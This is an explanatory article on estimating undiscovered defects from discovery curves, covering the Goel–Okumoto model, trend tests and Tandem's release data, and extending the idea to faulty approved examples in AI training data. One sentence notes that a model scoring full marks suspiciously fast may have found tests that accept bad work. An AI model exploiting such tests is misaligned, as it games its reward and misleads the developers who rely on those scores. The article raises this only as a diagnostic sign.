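# Estimating undiscovered defects from discovery curves, in software and in AI training data

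## What a discovery curve is and how it yields an estimate

A discovery curve plots a running count of the distinct defects found in a product against the amount of searching done. The horizontal axis measures exposure, which may be hours of running the program, test cases, pages re-read or any other unit that tracks the chance of finding a defect. The count usually climbs fast at first, because there are many defects to find, and later flattens. Since the 1970s software engineers have used the shape of that flattening to estimate how many defects nobody has found yet. They fit formulas to the curve called reliability growth models, because a program becomes more reliable as its defects are removed. The defects still undiscovered at a given moment are the residual defects, which appear on the graph as the gap between the curve and the level it is climbing toward.

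### Mistakes, defects and failures

People use the word "bug" for several things that an estimate has to keep apart. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the entry syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, distinguishes mistakes, defects and failures. A person makes a mistake, perhaps because they are rushed or tired, or because the work is complicated. The mistake leaves a defect, which is a flaw in the code or in a document such as a requirements specification. When someone runs the flawed code, the program may do the wrong thing, which is a failure. Some defects cause a failure every time the code runs, some only in particular circumstances, and some never.

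Ministry of Testing's *Defect leakage* gives the example of a mobile banking app whose makers tested its transactions, security and performance before release. Users then discovered that recurring payments failed when the schedule crossed a daylight-saving change. Suppose a programmer had assumed that every day lasts 24 hours. The assumption was the mistake, the line of code built on it was the defect, and the missed payment was the failure. The defect was also an escaped defect, because the checks before release missed it and it was still in the product afterwards. It escaped on the day of release and would count as escaped even if no user had ever noticed it.

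"Error" has several meanings in this field. ISTQB uses it for a human slip. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, prefers "mistake" for the slip and uses "error" mainly for a wrong value inside a running program. People who work with data use it for a wrong entry in a dataset, which is the sense that matters for AI training data.

A reviewer can also find a defect without seeing a failure, by reading the code rather than running it. ISTQB calls this static testing. The detector is whatever finds the defect, whether a reviewer, a test suite, an audit team or an AI model.

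### Three rounds of search

Suppose a team searches a program in three equal rounds and fixes every defect it finds. It finds 80 defects in the first round, 40 in the second and 20 in the third. If the number keeps halving, the team will find 10, 5, 2.5 and so on in later rounds, for a total of 20 more. It has already found 140, so the program began with about 160.

| Round | New defects | Found so far | Still undiscovered |
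|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 140 | 20 |
| 4 (forecast) | 10 | 150 | 10 |
| 5 (forecast) | 5 | 155 | 5 |

The number of defects found halves each round because fewer remain, even though the searchers work just as hard. If a program has 160 defects and searchers have a one-in-two chance of finding any remaining defect in a round, they find 80 on average in the first round, 40 of the remaining 80 in the second, and so on. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996), a study of four software releases at the computer maker Tandem, gives the same reason for the shape of real discovery curves. Engineers fix each defect as they find it, so the next one takes longer to find.

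More generally, if each round finds r times as many new defects as the one before, for some constant r below 1, the number still undiscovered is the last round's yield multiplied by r/(1 − r). If the last round found 20 defects, the estimate is 20 when r is 0.5, 30 when r is 0.6, and about 13 when r is 0.4, so a small error in the ratio changes the estimate considerably. The result is also an average. Even if the program had held exactly 160 defects, each with exactly a one-in-two chance of discovery per round, the number left after three rounds would vary around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.

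Real records are less regular. Lyu gives a typical one, in which testers saw 24 failures in nine eight-hour periods, with counts of 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The trend is downward, but the fourth period has the highest count, and no steady ratio is visible. Engineers therefore fit a formula to the whole record. The best known, the Goel–Okumoto model, is in effect the halving sum with a smooth curve in place of rounds.

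### What the sum takes for granted

The figure of 20 depends on conditions that we cannot confirm from the three counts alone. Lyu lists much the same conditions for the earliest published growth model.

One condition is that all 160 defects are in the program when the search starts and none are added later. Programmers break this condition when a repair introduces a new defect, or when they add a feature halfway through the search. If they add a module after the third round, its defects could not have appeared in the counts, so the estimate of 20 leaves them out.

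The rounds must also involve equal effort. Suppose the team had spent 100 hours on the first round, 50 on the second and 25 on the third. The counts of 80, 40 and 20 would then each work out to 0.8 defects per hour, and the discovery curve plotted against hours would be a straight line. The counts would have fallen only because the team spent less time looking, so the fall would be no reason to think that the defects were running out.

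The defects must also be about equally easy to find. Lyu explains that they may not be, because a defect causes a failure only on certain inputs, and its chance of discovery depends on how many such inputs there are and how often people use them. Suppose a program has 156 defects that each have a one-in-two chance of discovery per round, and another 200 that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance. Three rounds would find about 80, 41 and 21 defects. A team would see the counts nearly halve each round and conclude that about 20 defects remained, when the true number would be about 214. Lyu argues that the simple exponential curve is still a first approximation to any case with a finite number of defects, so it tolerates some departure from its assumptions. That argument is reasonable when the defects differ mildly, but it helps little when there is a large group that the detector almost never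 catches, because such a group barely affects the early counts.

Finally, the team must remove each defect it finds, mainly to prevent double counting. Otherwise the second round would again find 80 of the original 160 defects, about 40 of them repeats, and a team that counted the repeats would record 80 in both rounds. If the team can recognise repeats and leave them out of the count, as Lyu allows, the calculation still works.

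Lyu adds the condition that people must keep using the software in much the same way as they did while the record was building up. The 20 are defects that more searching of the same kind would eventually find, so they exclude any flaw the detector cannot find. A related ISTQB testing principle is that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

### Where the method came from

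Much of the early work came out of military and telephone projects. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, credits G. R. Hudson with the first software reliability model, in 1967, though Hudson's memo was not openly published. By 1971 Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda were building models for a US Navy tactical data system. In the model they published in 1972, every defect contributes the same amount to the program's failure rate, so each repair lowers the rate by the same amount. In 1975 John Musa of Bell Laboratories replaced the calendar time used in earlier models with execution time, the time the processor actually spends running the program. Goel and Okumoto published a continuous version of the Jelinski–Moranda model in 1979, which Lyu regards as indistinguishable from the original for practical purposes. According to Pai (2002), in *A Survey of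 Software Reliability Models*, the two models differ in how they treat the starting number of defects, which is a fixed count for Jelinski and Moranda and an expected value for Goel and Okumoto.

The mathematics of these models was better developed than the evidence for them. Shape of Code's *1970s* (2024), a sceptical retrospective, says that the standard textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto relies on small datasets, and that later researchers have also used datasets with very few rows. It adds that researchers have rarely studied the programmers who make the mistakes or the users who encounter them. Both groups affect whether the assumptions above hold, because what programmers do determines whether the stock of defects stays fixed, and how people use a program determines which defects are easy to find.

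### What the estimate is for

A manager with an estimate of 20 residual defects can decide whether that is few enough to ship the product. If it is not, the same calculation shows that two more rounds of equal effort should bring the number down to about 5. Wood names this release decision as a main purpose of growth models, together with planning customer support after release. The residual count is an upper limit on the number of different failures customers could encounter, which helps a company decide how many engineers to keep on repairs. Customers may encounter fewer failures, because some of the remaining defects may lie in code that no customer ever runs.

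Lyu reports an objection from Bayesian statisticians to counting defects at all. A program with several defects in seldom-used code may well be more dependable than one with a single defect in a part that everybody uses, so they would rather forecast how often the program fails. Wood would not dispute this logic but had a practical reason for counting defects. Hours in a test laboratory are hard to convert into hours of customer use, and a count of remaining defects avoids the conversion.

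The estimate can also be used to judge the checks. In the example, the three rounds caught 140 of an estimated 160 defects, or 87.5 per cent. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines a similar ratio, the defect detection percentage, as the number of defects found at one level of testing divided by that number plus the number found later by any means. Defect removal efficiency is also similar, but counts later discoveries over a fixed period after release. Both ratios can be calculated only after those later discoveries are made, whereas a discovery curve gives a figure at once, provided that its assumptions hold.

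### Approved examples in AI training

Developers of AI models have a similar worry about their training data. After training a language model on a very large body of text, they usually train it further on smaller sets of examples, many of which people have written, judged or checked. An approved example is one that has passed human review.

In the simplest form, a person reads a question and a model's reply, then scores the reply or marks it right or wrong, often using written guidelines. Developers may train the model to imitate the replies with high grades. In a preference comparison, the person sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers can use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer, and then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A third form is a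 task with tests, such as a broken program with automatic checks for whether a repair works. Here the reviewer has to validate the task itself by checking that the instructions are clear and that the tests accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. During training, the model attempts the task and receives a reward when its attempt passes.

One person may approve a training example alone, a second may review the first one's work, or several may judge it separately and keep it only if they agree. Under any of these procedures, some of the approved examples that go into the training set may be wrong, and these are the counterparts of escaped defects in software. For example, a grader may have passed a false answer, a reviewer may have chosen the worse of two replies, or a test may reject a good solution.

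Defects in training data can come to light in several ways. The developer may ask people to re-review approved examples, or have an audit team examine a sample. Both resemble static testing, since the person reading the example finds the error directly. Odd training results are a less direct sign. If a model never passes a certain task, however capable it becomes, an engineer may inspect the task and find that its tests are broken. If a model gets full marks suspiciously fast, it may have found tests that accept bad work. Users may also complain that the finished model keeps repeating the same false claim, which the developer may trace to a handful of approved answers. Odd results and complaints are closer to software failures, because someone must still find the example responsible, if any single example is. Correcting that example repairs the dataset, but a model already trained on it keeps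 what it learned until its developers retrain it.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 approved examples and orders three more rounds of review, which turn up 80, 40 and 20 new errors. A software engineer with the same counts and some confidence in the assumptions would estimate that 20 defects remained. The question is whether the developer can draw the same conclusion about the 10,000 examples and, if not, how the re-review would have to change to justify it.

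## Preparing the record of discoveries

The counts of 80, 40 and 20 in the earlier example were already prepared. In a real project, an engineer has to turn a pile of testers' reports into a running count of defects against exposure. The engineer decides what counts as one defect, removes duplicates and false reports, sets a minimum severity, chooses a unit of exposure, and marks every date on which the product or the search changed. It is worth checking whether discoveries are slowing down, and fitting a curve if they are, only after these steps. The decisions can greatly affect the estimate. For one release at Tandem, changing only the unit of exposure moved the final estimate of total defects from 52 to 85.

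### What counts as one defect

Tandem's staff filed a problem report whenever they suspected a defect, and developers checked whether each report described a new one. Wood estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the reports filed during testing did not describe a new defect. Some came from people who had misunderstood how the software should behave, but most were repeats, because several groups were using the same products at once. The share of reports that described no new defect usually rose after release, when many customers could run into the same failure.

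Wood left out the false reports and counted each defect once, however many people reported it. A defect found while testing one release may have been in the code since an earlier one, but Tandem assigned every defect to the release under test because its developers could rarely tell when it had entered the code. The count for a release therefore includes inherited defects and omits some new ones that will surface only in later releases. Wood expected the two errors to be similar in size, which is plausible when successive releases are alike.

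Tandem's developers analysed about half of the reports within a week and 90 per cent within two, so a reliable count of confirmed defects was about two weeks out of date. Managers deciding whether to ship need a more current estimate, so Wood tried fitting the curve to all the reports and multiplying the result by the share that had turned out to be defects. For Release 2, the curve predicted 278 reports in total, of which 62 per cent, or 171, would be defects. Fitting the curve to confirmed defects alone gave 184. For Release 3, the two methods gave 88 and 84.

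The raw reports were a usable substitute for genuine defects, and the forecast stabilised sooner because there were more of them. This substitution depends on the share of reports that are genuine defects staying roughly constant. That share fell only from 64 to 60 per cent in the last four weeks of Release 3, but it would probably not stay constant in a record that continued past the release date, because repeat reports become more common once customers have the software.

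In *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) had to rely on reports because they collected about 384,000 of them from 88 open-source projects, too many to investigate one by one. They kept those that a project had labelled with a word such as "bug" or "defect", dropped those marked as duplicates, and counted each of the rest as one defect. Some false reports must have survived this filter. If false reports make up a steady tenth of the record, they inflate the estimated total in the same proportion as the record, but the shape of the curve stays the same. If their share changes over time, they do more harm because they also change the shape of the curve.

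The record also needs a rule for which severities to count. Tandem graded defects from 0, which a customer could tolerate indefinitely, to 3, which was intolerable. Wood used only grades 2 and 3, because testers seldom reported minor flaws that did not delay their work. His estimates therefore exclude minor defects. The cut-off must also stay the same throughout the record. If testers start reporting trivial flaws halfway through, the curve steepens even though the software has not changed.

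### The unit of exposure

Wood compared calendar weeks, test cases and execution hours as measures of how much testing Tandem had done. Before publishing, he rescaled the data so that Release 1 had 100 defects and 10,000 hours, which hid the company's real figures but kept the proportions. The table gives the Goel–Okumoto model's predictions of the total number of defects in Release 4, made in each of the last five weeks of testing.

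| Week | Defects found so far | Predicted total, execution hours | Predicted total, calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39 | 48 | 457 |
| 16 | 39 | 48 | 178 |
| 17 | 41 | 50 | 125 |
| 18 | 42 | 51 | 101 |
| 19 | 42 | 52 | 85 |

The prediction stayed between 48 and 52 when Wood measured testing time in execution hours. With calendar weeks, the fit did not converge before week 15, and the prediction then fell by four-fifths and was still falling when testing ended.

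Tandem's testers ran 1,393 hours of tests in the first four weeks together, fewer than the 1,618 they ran in week 11 alone, and in week 18 they ran only 6. A calendar axis gives all these weeks the same width. Few defects turned up in the early weeks, partly because there was little testing, so on the calendar axis the curve rose slowly at first and stayed nearly straight for a long time. A nearly straight curve implies that a great many defects remain.

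Counting test cases also gave poor predictions. For Release 3, the predicted totals in the last four weeks were 204, 152, 137 and 132 using test cases, compared with 107, 93, 87 and 84 using execution hours. Some of Tandem's suites ran 100 tests in an hour, while more elaborate tests took 24 hours and put the software under more stress. Many of the quick automated tests came early. By week 4 the team had run 31 per cent of its test cases but used only 23 per cent of its execution hours, so counting cases stretched the early part of the curve and straightened it. Wood reports similar results for the other releases. The evidence comes from one company, however, and he accepts that test cases would be a good measure if every test had about the same chance of finding a defect.

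The hours also have to include those of the people finding the defects. For the first three releases, Wood counted only the hours of the quality assurance groups responsible for the products. Other groups also reported defects, but all the groups were working roughly in sync. In Release 4 they were not, so he added the hours of other test groups that were reporting many defects.

Tandem often reran tests to check a repair, and a rerun seems less likely than a first run to reveal a new defect. But when Wood counted rerun hours at half weight, the final prediction for Release 1 rose from 133 to 159, further from the 134 defects eventually found, and he went back to counting all hours equally.

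Wood found that the model did not need exact dates. Testers sometimes saved up their reports until the end of the week, so he trusted only weekly totals. To test whether this affected the results, he spread the Release 4 defects across the days of each week, once at random and once in a fixed pattern, and refitted the model. From week 13 onward, the results of the three fits never differed by more than 2 defects.

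### When the product changes during the search

In a 1997 paper, Wood described two main ways in which Tandem's testing departed from the models' assumptions. Some tests were better than others at finding defects, and new code was added during testing. An engineer can usually ignore the effect of a small repair on the curve, but a large addition makes discoveries speed up again, so the curve flattens, steepens and then flattens a second time.

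Suppose that in the earlier example, two rounds find 80 and then 40 of the 160 defects, and the programmers then add a module with 120 more. The number undiscovered is 160 again, and the next two rounds again find 80 and 40. No single exponential curve passes through 80, 40, 80 and 40.

Wood took the two-stage adjustment from the textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto. It moves each discovery to the time when the team would have been expected to make it if the new code had been there from the start. The adjustment uses the Goel–Okumoto formula, m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)), where m(t) is the number of defects expected by time t, a is the expected total, and b is the discovery rate per defect.

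The engineer first fits the formula to the record before the change, which gives a₁ and b₁, and then fits it to the record after the change, restarting both the clock and the count at zero. In the example, the second fit gives 160 defects, and adding the 120 already found gives a₂ = 280 for the enlarged program. Wood's instructions leave out this addition, but the formulas require it. Without it, the number already found can exceed a₂, and the logarithm in the next step is then undefined.

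The next step is to work out how long the first D₁ discoveries would have taken in the enlarged program. Setting D₁ = a₂(1 − e^(−b₂τ)) and solving for the time τ gives

τ = −(1/b₂) ln(1 − D₁/a₂).

In the example D₁ is 120 and τ is about 0.81 rounds, when the team actually took 2. Every discovery after the change therefore moves about 1.19 rounds earlier. A discovery made before the change, at time tᵢ, moves by the same reasoning to

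τᵢ = −(1/b₂) ln(1 − (a₁/a₂)(1 − e^(−b₁tᵢ))).

The adjusted record has 120 defects discovered by 0.81 rounds, 200 by 1.81 and 240 by 2.81. All three points lie on one exponential curve that approaches 280, so a final fit correctly gives 40 residual defects.

Tandem needed the adjustment because Release 3 was Release 2 with some added functions and better performance, and testing of the two overlapped. The model estimated 64 residual defects for Release 2 on its own. Wood then treated the two releases as a single program that had received new code after about 9,700 hours. The adjusted fit estimated 214 defects in total. Testers had already found 181, which left 33, much closer to the 28 that appeared in the following year. Wood could make this adjustment only because he knew when Release 3 had entered testing, so the engineer should record such dates as they occur.

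IEEE (2008), the professional institute for electrical and electronics engineers, described a simpler correction in an earlier edition of its guide to software reliability, standard 1633. On a project whose code was still growing, engineers divided each month's problem count by the amount of code under test to get problems per 100,000 lines. This needs no second fit, but it assumes that testers find defects at the same rate per line in new code as in code they have been testing for months.

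### Checking that discoveries are slowing down

The Laplace trend test compares the average time of discovery with the midpoint of the record. If defects keep turning up at a steady rate, the discoveries spread evenly over the T hours of testing and their average falls near T/2. If they are running out, most of the discoveries come early and the average is lower. As Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, explains, with no trend each discovery is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T, so its time has a mean of T/2 and a variance of T²/12. The average of n such times has a standard deviation of T√(1/(12n)). Dividing the gap by this standard deviation gives the test statistic:

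u = (mean discovery time − T/2) / (T √(1/(12n)))

A negative u points to a decline. When there is no trend, chance alone produces a value below −1.64 about one time in 20.

For Tandem's Release 1, n is 100 and T is 10,000 hours. Wood's table has only weekly totals, but if we place each defect at the midpoint of its week, the average discovery time is about 3,643 hours. That is 1,357 hours before the halfway point. The standard deviation is 289 hours, so u is about −4.7, which indicates a clear decline in the discovery rate.

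The midpoints are an approximation, and Minitab offers the Laplace test only for exact times, according to its *Methods and formulas for trend tests in Parametric Growth Curve*. The approximation doesn't change the conclusion here, because u would still be about −3.7 even if every defect had turned up in the last minute of its week. The rescaling matters more, because the magnitude of u grows with the square root of the number of defects, and Tandem's actual number is unknown. If it was 25 rather than 100, u would be about −2.35, which still indicates a decline.

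If the rate of discovery shows no decline, the engineer should not extrapolate. Mičko and colleagues put the trend test before any model fitting and warn that without a decline the models may not give reasonable results. The early rate of discovery depends on the number of defects multiplied by the chance of finding each one, and the engineer can tell the two apart only from the bend in the curve. A straight discovery curve fits 500 defects about as well as 5,000 that are each a tenth as likely to be found.

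Wood's weekly figures show this happening. The table below gives his predicted totals and the values of u calculated from his counts, with the same caveat about rescaling.

| Record | Week | u | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 3, execution hours | 7 | +0.2 | 400 or 5,000 |
| Release 3, execution hours | 8 | −1.2 | 163 |
| Release 3, execution hours | 12 | −3.2 | 84 |
| Release 4, calendar weeks | 14 | 0.0 | none |
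| Release 4, calendar weeks | 15 | −0.5 | 457 |
| Release 4, calendar weeks | 19 | −1.9 | 85 |
| Release 4, execution hours | 19 | −1.9 | 52 |

In week 7 of Release 3, the discovery rate showed no decline. Wood estimated a total of 5,000 defects when he entered the hours themselves and 400 when he entered them as a percentage of the hours planned, although changing the scale should not change the total. He puts the true total at about 100. A team in this position can keep testing until the rate declines, or look for a date in the record marked as the arrival of new code and split the record there.

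A decline does not guarantee a good forecast. The two entries for Release 4 in week 19 have almost the same u but very different totals. On the calendar axis, some of the decline came from reduced testing, since the testers ran fewer hours in the last five weeks combined than in week 11. The paper *Software Reliability Trend Analyses* also warns that a change in the trend may come from removing defects or from less effective testing. The Laplace test cannot distinguish these causes, so the engineer has to check the record of hours and test changes before treating a decline as progress.

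IEEE (2017), the current edition of recommended practice 1633, groups growth models by the trend in the rate of defects. One group is for a rate that is peaking, one for a rate that is decreasing, one for a rate that rises before it falls, and one for use whatever the trend. An engineer following the document therefore has to establish the trend before choosing a model from any group but the last. The Goel–Okumoto model, for example, suits a record in which the rate is already declining, because its rate of discovery falls from the start. The document also covers procedures for collecting the data and ways of applying the methods when a team builds its software in increments.

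## Fitting the Goel–Okumoto model

The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that a team finds defects at a rate proportional to the number it has not yet found. This is a continuous version of the earlier halving example. The engineer estimates the curve's two unknowns from the record: the expected total number of defects, a, and the discovery rate per undiscovered defect, b.

### From the premise to the curve

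If the team can expect to have found m(t) defects after t hours, a − m(t) are still undiscovered, and the premise becomes a differential equation:

dm/dt = b(a − m(t))

Both *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024) and *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) start from this equation. It is easiest to solve for the undiscovered defects, r(t) = a − m(t). Since a is constant, r falls exactly as fast as m rises, so dr/dt = −br. A quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size decays exponentially, and at the start all a defects are undiscovered, so r(t) = ae^(−bt). Subtracting this from a gives the curve:

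m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The expected number of defects remaining after T hours of testing is ae^(−bT). In the three-round example, a is 160 and b is ln 2, or about 0.69 per round. The model gives cumulative totals of 80, 120 and 140 defects found after the three rounds, with 20 left.

*Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (Pritchard, Mitra and Nagaraju, 2024) defines *a* as the number of distinct defects the team would expect to find if it tested indefinitely.

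### Adding chance

The curve gives only an average, and real counts scatter around it. Goel and Okumoto described the scatter with a non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which the count starts at zero and the numbers found in separate stretches of testing are independent. In a very short stretch, the chance of one discovery is the current rate multiplied by the length of the stretch, and the chance of two or more is negligible. "Non-homogeneous" means that the rate can change over time, and here it falls as abe^(−bt).

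Under these assumptions, the number of defects found by time t has a Poisson distribution with mean m(t), so the probability of finding exactly k is m(t)^k e^(−m(t))/k!. The number found between any two times also has a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the rise in the curve between them. So does the number remaining at time T, with mean ae^(−bT). The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so if the mean number remaining is 20, the standard deviation is about 4.5. This is slightly more than in the earlier example, where the program held exactly 160 defects, because the total is now random too.

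In *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*, Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen object that the discovery rate in the Goel–Okumoto model depends only on time. If testers happen to find most of the defects early, fewer are left and later discoveries should slow down. This happens in the Jelinski–Moranda model, where each discovery lowers the rate. The Goel–Okumoto rate follows the same curve however many defects have been found, and it never reaches zero. Geurts et al. suggest treating the model as an easier-to-analyse approximation to the older Jelinski–Moranda model.

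### The likelihood and its two equations

Suppose the team found n defects in T hours, at times t₁ to tₙ, and let Σt be the sum of those times. The likelihood is the probability of this record for given values of a and b. It multiplies the discovery rate at each tᵢ by the chance of finding nothing in between, which is e^(−m(T)):

L = aⁿ bⁿ e^(−bΣt) e^(−a(1 − e^(−bT)))

The maximum likelihood method chooses the a and b that make L as large as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm:

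ln L = n ln a + n ln b − bΣt − a(1 − e^(−bT))

At the maximum, the slope of ln L is zero in both directions. Differentiating with respect to a gives n/a = 1 − e^(−bT), or

a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)).

This makes the fitted curve pass exactly through the last point of the record. Differentiating with respect to b gives n/b = Σt + aTe^(−bT), and substituting the expression for a turns this into

n/b = Σt + nT/(e^(bT) − 1).

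The second equation contains only b. It has no closed-form solution, so a computer finds b by trial and improvement and then calculates a from the first equation.

### When the fit fails

Dividing the second equation by nT and writing x for bT gives

mean discovery time / T = 1/x − 1/(e^x − 1).

The right-hand side is the average discovery time, as a fraction of the test's length, when the discovery rate falls exponentially. It approaches one half as x approaches zero, which corresponds to a steady rate, and it decreases as x grows. The equation therefore has a positive solution only if the mean discovery time is below T/2, or equivalently, if the Laplace trend statistic is negative. The table shows what happens when the mean is close to T/2.

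| Mean discovery time as a share of T | bT | Estimated total per 100 found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.281 | 3.0 | 105 |
| 0.365 | 1.7 | 122 |
| 0.418 | 1.0 | 158 |
| 0.459 | 0.5 | 254 |
| 0.492 | 0.1 | 1,051 |

The estimated total number of defects quadruples when the average discovery time moves from 0.459 to 0.492 of the test's length. If the average is one half or more, the likelihood keeps rising as a grows and b shrinks, and the fitted curve approaches a straight line. A solver then either reports a failure or stops at a very large total that depends on its starting values.

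Hossain and Dahiya (1993), in *Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimates to be finite, positive and unique. Geurts and colleagues had also warned that the estimates do not exist when the observed failure rate does not fall, and proved that the chance of this happening shrinks toward zero as the number of defects in the program grows, if the model is right.

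When few defects have been found, the fit can have a considerable chance of failing. Suppose a program is expected to have 64 defects and the team has found 25 by the time bT reaches 0.5. Even if the model is exactly right, the mean discovery time will fall past the midpoint of testing nearly one time in four, and the fit will fail. A failed fit therefore means that the record sets no upper limit on the number of defects, not that the number is huge. The cause may be that testing has been too short or that new code arrived late.

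### Tandem's Release 1

The table sets out the calculation for the first of Wood's four releases. It again places each defect at the midpoint of its week.

| Week | Hours by end of week | New defects | Midpoint | New defects × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 519 | 16 | 259.5 | 4,152 |
| 2 | 968 | 8 | 743.5 | 5,948 |
| 3 | 1,430 | 3 | 1,199 | 3,597 |
| 4 | 1,893 | 6 | 1,661.5 | 9,969 |
| 5 | 2,490 | 8 | 2,191.5 | 17,532 |
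| 6 | 3,058 | 8 | 2,774 | 22,192 |
| 7 | 3,625 | 5 | 3,341.5 | 16,707.5 |
| 8 | 4,422 | 4 | 4,023.5 | 16,094 |
| 9 | 5,218 | 11 | 4,820 | 53,020 |
| 10 | 5,823 | 6 | 5,520.5 | 33,123 |
| 11 | 6,539 | 6 | 6,181 | 37,086 |
| 12 | 7,083 | 5 | 6,811 | 34,055 |
| 13 | 7,487 | 4 | 7,285 | 29,140 |
| 14 | 7,846 | 3 | 7,666.5 | 22,999.5 |
| 15 | 8,205 | 3 | 8,025.5 | 24,076.5 |
| 16 | 8,564 | 2 | 8,384.5 | 16,769 |
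| 17 | 8,923 | 1 | 8,743.5 | 8,743.5 |
| 18 | 9,282 | 1 | 9,102.5 | 9,102.5 |
| 19 | 9,641 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 364,306.5 |

Dividing the total by 100 gives the same mean discovery time as in the trend test, about 3,643 hours, which is 0.3643 of the test. A solution therefore exists, and the remaining task is to find the x for which 1/x − 1/(e^x − 1) equals 0.3643. Trying 1.6 gives 0.3720, 1.7 gives 0.3647 and 1.8 gives 0.3575, so x is just above 1.7. A finer search gives 1.706. Since x is bT and T is 10,000, b is about 0.00017 per hour. The first equation then gives

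a = 100/(1 − e^(−1.706)) ≈ 122,

so about 22 defects remain. Wood used a version of the likelihood for weekly counts, which does not need midpoints, and also got 122.

At a rate of 0.00017 per hour, each undiscovered defect had about a 1.7 per cent chance of being found in the next 100 hours, and testers needed about 4,100 hours to halve the number remaining. The model predicts that another 500 hours of testing would have found 1.8 new defects on average, with a 16 per cent chance of finding none. Reducing the expected number remaining from 22 to 10 would have taken about 4,700 more hours, nearly half as long as the testing already done.

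For his main results, however, Wood used least squares. He chose the a and b that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the cumulative count at the end of each week and the curve. This gave an estimate of 133 defects in total, or 33 remaining. Repeating his calculation gives a b of about 0.000147 per hour and a curve that reaches 103 defects at hour 10,000, when the testers had found only 100.

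The totals from the two methods differ by only 9 per cent, but the least-squares estimate of remaining defects is about 50 per cent larger. Maximum likelihood gives full weight to the hours at the end when testers found nothing. Least squares treats the 20 cumulative counts as separate measurements, although each one includes all the discoveries before it. Wood still preferred least squares for estimating the total, because its estimates varied slightly less from week to week in most releases and came slightly closer to the number of defects later found in the field. Least squares also works with any growth formula in an ordinary spreadsheet. Wood preferred maximum likelihood for confidence intervals.

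### A 95 per cent interval for the total

The interval depends on how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of its maximum. If it falls steeply, only values of b close to the estimate fit the record well. Substituting the equation for a into ln L leaves a function of b alone, and its curvature with respect to x is

n[1/x² − e^x/(e^x − 1)²].

For Release 1 the bracket is about 0.0725, and multiplying by 100 gives 7.25. The standard error of x is one divided by the square root of 7.25, or 0.37. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0.98 to 2.43. Putting these limits into a = 100/(1 − e^(−x)) gives totals of 160 and 110.

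The number of defects remaining could therefore be from 10 to 60. The interval extends 38 above the estimate of 122 but only 12 below it. This asymmetry makes sense because the total can't be less than the 100 already found, while a slightly slower decline in the discovery rate would mean that many more remain.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in b, because the calculation treats the count of 100 discoveries as exact. Even if the engineer knew a and b perfectly, the number of defects left would vary around 22 with a standard deviation of nearly 5. Allowing for chance in both the number found and the number left raises the standard deviation of the forecast only from about 10 to about 11.

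A more serious omission is that the interval assumes the exponential curve is correct. Pritchard and colleagues point out that models of this type fit a smooth curve and miss changes in the discovery process. One of their datasets, with 104 failures, looks more like two straight lines that meet partway through. The formula would still produce an interval for such data, but the interval would not account for the poor fit.

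Wood's rescaling also affects the interval's width, because these intervals do not scale with the data. In the rescaled units, the interval would run from about 104 to 450 if Tandem's real count for Release 1 was 25 rather than 100, and from 114 to 135 if it was 400.

Longer testing does not always make the estimate of a more precise. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the estimates do not converge on the true values even if testing continues forever. After endless testing, the team has found every defect it can find, and the estimate of a equals that count. But a is the mean of the distribution from which the count was drawn, and one program gives only one draw. A manager need not worry about this, because by then no defects remain to be found, but the theory behind the intervals depends on a large number of defects rather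 than a long test. Geurts and colleagues therefore fixed the length of the test in their proofs and let the number of defects grow.

### The intervals for Release 4

Release 4 had only 42 defects on the rescaled figures. Wood published 90 per cent intervals for it, with limits at 5 and 95 per cent. These are some of his maximum likelihood results:

| Week | Defects found | Estimated total | Lower limit | Upper limit |
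|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32 | 38 | 35 | 46 |
| 14 | 38 | 51 | 44 | 78 |
| 16 | 39 | 52 | 45 | 74 |
| 18 | 42 | 63 | 51 | 111 |
| 19 | 42 | 62 | 51 | 106 |

He gives the width of the final interval as 106 − 51 = 65 and concludes that it is more than three times the predicted number of residual defects, 62 − 42 = 20. The width is actually 55, or 2.75 times the prediction, which is still wide enough to support his complaint that managers would want a narrower interval.

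The limits may also be too narrow for the published counts. With 42 defects and an estimated total of 62, his formula gives an interval from about 48 to 210. He may have calculated the limits from Tandem's real counts and then rescaled them, which would make them narrower if the real counts were larger. Either way, the record contains little evidence against a total well above 62.

Least squares produced less believable intervals. One version, which compared the logarithms of the weekly discovery rates, gave an interval of −3,196 to 3,846 in week 18. It could not be calculated in week 19 because the testers found no defects that week and zero has no logarithm. The version that Wood used for his main results estimated a total of 52 in week 19, with an interval of 48 to 56, but its intervals in weeks 12 to 14 had not included 52. This version's intervals were too narrow partly because it assumes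 that errors in the cumulative counts are independent, but an unusually productive week raises every later count. Wood tried a second formula based on the Poisson distribution and got 40 to 64, but the lower limit is below the 42 defects already found. He considered none of the intervals satisfactory and the maximum likelihood ones the most credible.

### How the estimate moved from week to week

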